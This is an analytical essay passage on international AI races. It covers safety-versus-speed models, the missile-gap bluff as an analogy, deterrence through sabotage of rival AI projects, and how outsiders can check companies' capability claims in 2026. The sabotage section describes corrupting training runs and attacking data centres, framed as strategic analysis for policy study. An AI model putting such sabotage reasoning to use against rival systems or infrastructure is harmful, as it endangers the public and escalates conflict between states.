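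Suppose the leader is ahead by a margin Δ. To overtake it, the second team must accept a safety level lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader's safety is *s* and the enmity between the teams is *e*, winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is better for the second team only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader can raise its safety to that level without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety, but a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

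Nobody lies in this model, but a lie is easy to add. Suppose the leader's skill is 1.5 and the other team's is 0.5, with the same enmity. The leader is so far ahead that it can be completely safe. If the weaker team then convinces the leader that the gap is smaller, by claiming a skill of 1.3, the leader cuts its safety to 0.4 and still wins. The weaker team gains nothing from the boast, which creates a 60 per cent chance of disaster and lowers the race's expected value to that team from 0.5 to 0.2.

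This resembles the view that Khrushchev's bluff backfired. But the main harms of the missile buildup were expense and a greater danger of war, while the teams in the model risk an accident with a technology they do not control.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) added luck to the model. Two states compete, and the one with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. How much more likely depends on a parameter called decisiveness, *m*. With a lead of 0.2, the stronger state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6 and 98 per cent if it is 20.

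States are tempted to cut corners only when a small lead matters, so risk generally rises with decisiveness (*m*). Decisiveness also changes the effect of openness. States that can see each other's strength may relax if they find they are far apart, or abandon caution if they find they are close. In the case the paper plots, openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. If a small advantage in AI research is likely to decide everything, as Thiessen fears, publishing exact capabilities could be a mistake.

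Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race as their example of a large supposed gap combined with secrecy. In their account, Khrushchev expected the Americans to give up once they thought they were far behind, but the Americans, who could not see the true balance, believed they were losing and raced. The paper suggests that the Americans might not have raced if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims.

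The first part fits the record fairly well, but the paper dates the sausages remark to October 1957, three years too early, which makes the remark look like a cause of the alarm. The suggestion about proof is hard to accept. If Khrushchev had displayed 300 working missiles, the United States would have had a better reason to build its own, because even a smaller force can deter an attack. In the model, the loser gains nothing from its effort, which may fit a race for a decisive AI system but does not fit missiles.

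Sputnik fits their theory better. It was a real achievement that everyone could observe, and the Americans, who were close behind, hurried and launched their own satellite within four months.

Knowing a rival's exact skill may encourage a company to gamble, but knowing that the rival has stopped makes it easier for the company to stop too. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that share a risk of disaster. When that risk is high enough, each would stop if and only if the others did, but if they cannot properly see whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition.

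### Sabotage before the rival is ready

These models leave out the possibility that a state attacks a rival, although a 2023 draft by Emery-Xu and colleagues notes that states may attack to prevent a shift in power. That possibility is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

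"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state which alone controlled an AI far more capable than people could dominate the others, and that a state which lost control of one could endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore try to stop such a project early. They could spy on it, secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply over computer networks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, each state should expect a bid for dominance to fail, and so should not make one. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and give each other more information about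 their projects.

An exaggerated claim of AI strength would be dangerous if states could secretly sabotage a rival's project. Suppose a state would lose 100 units if its rival succeeded, 2 if it used secret sabotage, and 40 if it struck openly and risked war. By the same reasoning as in Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war, sabotage is worthwhile if the rival's chance of success is above 2 per cent, and an open strike if it is above 40 per cent. A boast that raised the state's estimate of that chance from 1 to 4 per cent would therefore be enough to prompt sabotage, though not an open strike.

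Khrushchev claimed to have his missiles already, so he could hope that American fear of them would protect him. A company that says it will have a superhuman system in a year would get no such protection, and its claim gives foreign governments both a reason to interfere and a year to do it. If the company exaggerates to raise money, it keeps the investment, while its whole country may bear the retaliation. States would also be tempted to exaggerate their ability to sabotage, because the threat deters rivals only if they believe it.

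American restraint in 1961 gives little reason to expect similar restraint toward a rival's AI project. Even Kaysen's limited first strike might have killed a million people, whereas an attacker could corrupt a training run, possibly without killing anyone, and deny having done it.

Critics of the sabotage argument say that satellites can find a data centre but not a better algorithm, so a government could miss a real bid for dominance or mistake ordinary research for one. They also see no obvious point at which progress becomes a bid. They add that sabotage may only delay a project, and that the victim can scatter its computers, protect them better or retaliate elsewhere. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that American technology controls could already lead a "cornered China" to look for leverage, possibly around Taiwan. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks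 how China would react if the United States won the overwhelming advantage that some Americans want.

Poor visibility seems the most serious of these problems because it makes the others worse. Nuclear deterrence has worked without exact lines, but it relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice. With sabotage, a state has to act before the event it fears, based on a forecast. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects experts' views on whether the ambiguous period before AGI or the race itself is the greater danger. If states adopted the sabotage strategy, a false claim could do the most harm during that period.

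### Claims that outsiders can check

In late 2026 AI companies made several claims, some much easier for outsiders to check than others. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. People still have to confirm that such a program states the right theorem, but that is far easier than checking the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed the result with separate computer checks in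 *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. An engineer in Beijing could also confirm it, and a company with weak AI could not have faked it.

A proof does not show how often the model fails. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that OpenAI posted the papers on 6 October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew the three over a sign error. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, which means it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent. Checking a finished proof in Lean does not reveal how many attempts a company left out, and tests of the Soviet R-7 missile had a similar limit.

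OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, was harder to verify. It reported the company's pretraining loss over time, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it, would suggest a slowdown.

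Outsiders can use METR's analysis to see what the numbers imply if they are right, but nobody could repeat the measurements without access to the models and the code. OpenAI also wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. This statement is closer to Khrushchev's claims about production, because it concerns future strength and relies on past results for its credibility. But OpenAI hedged the statement and published its past measurements alongside it.

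On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

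Such a statement would be weak evidence by itself, because a company could make it without having found anything. But Britain's cyber security agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. Both companies also moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, which would be an expensive step if they had found nothing. This is a real example of the partial disclosure that might work between AI agents.

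The arrangement has limits. China has less reason than Britain's allies to trust the British agency, particularly after an American briefing. The companies also did not say which algorithms were weak, so people had to guess, as they once had to guess what Khrushchev meant by "enough". According to Bloomingbit, Bitcoin's price fell sharply even though the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

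Confirmation can also make a claim more provocative. A foreign government would have had no reason to act if it dismissed the statement as advertising, but if it believes the statement, it knows that two American companies, and probably the US government, understand weaknesses it may not have found. It can respond harmlessly by replacing its own cryptography, or it can speed up its AI programme or try to steal the methods.

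*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) indicates in its title that a rival may develop AI less safely when it learns that it is losing. The leader may become less careful too. In the earlier example, the leader cuts its safety to 0.4 when it believes that its rival's skill is 1.3, whether the rival has lied about this or proved it. Better evidence would expose a lie and let the leader be careful again. If the rival really is that strong, better evidence would only remove any doubt the leader still had.
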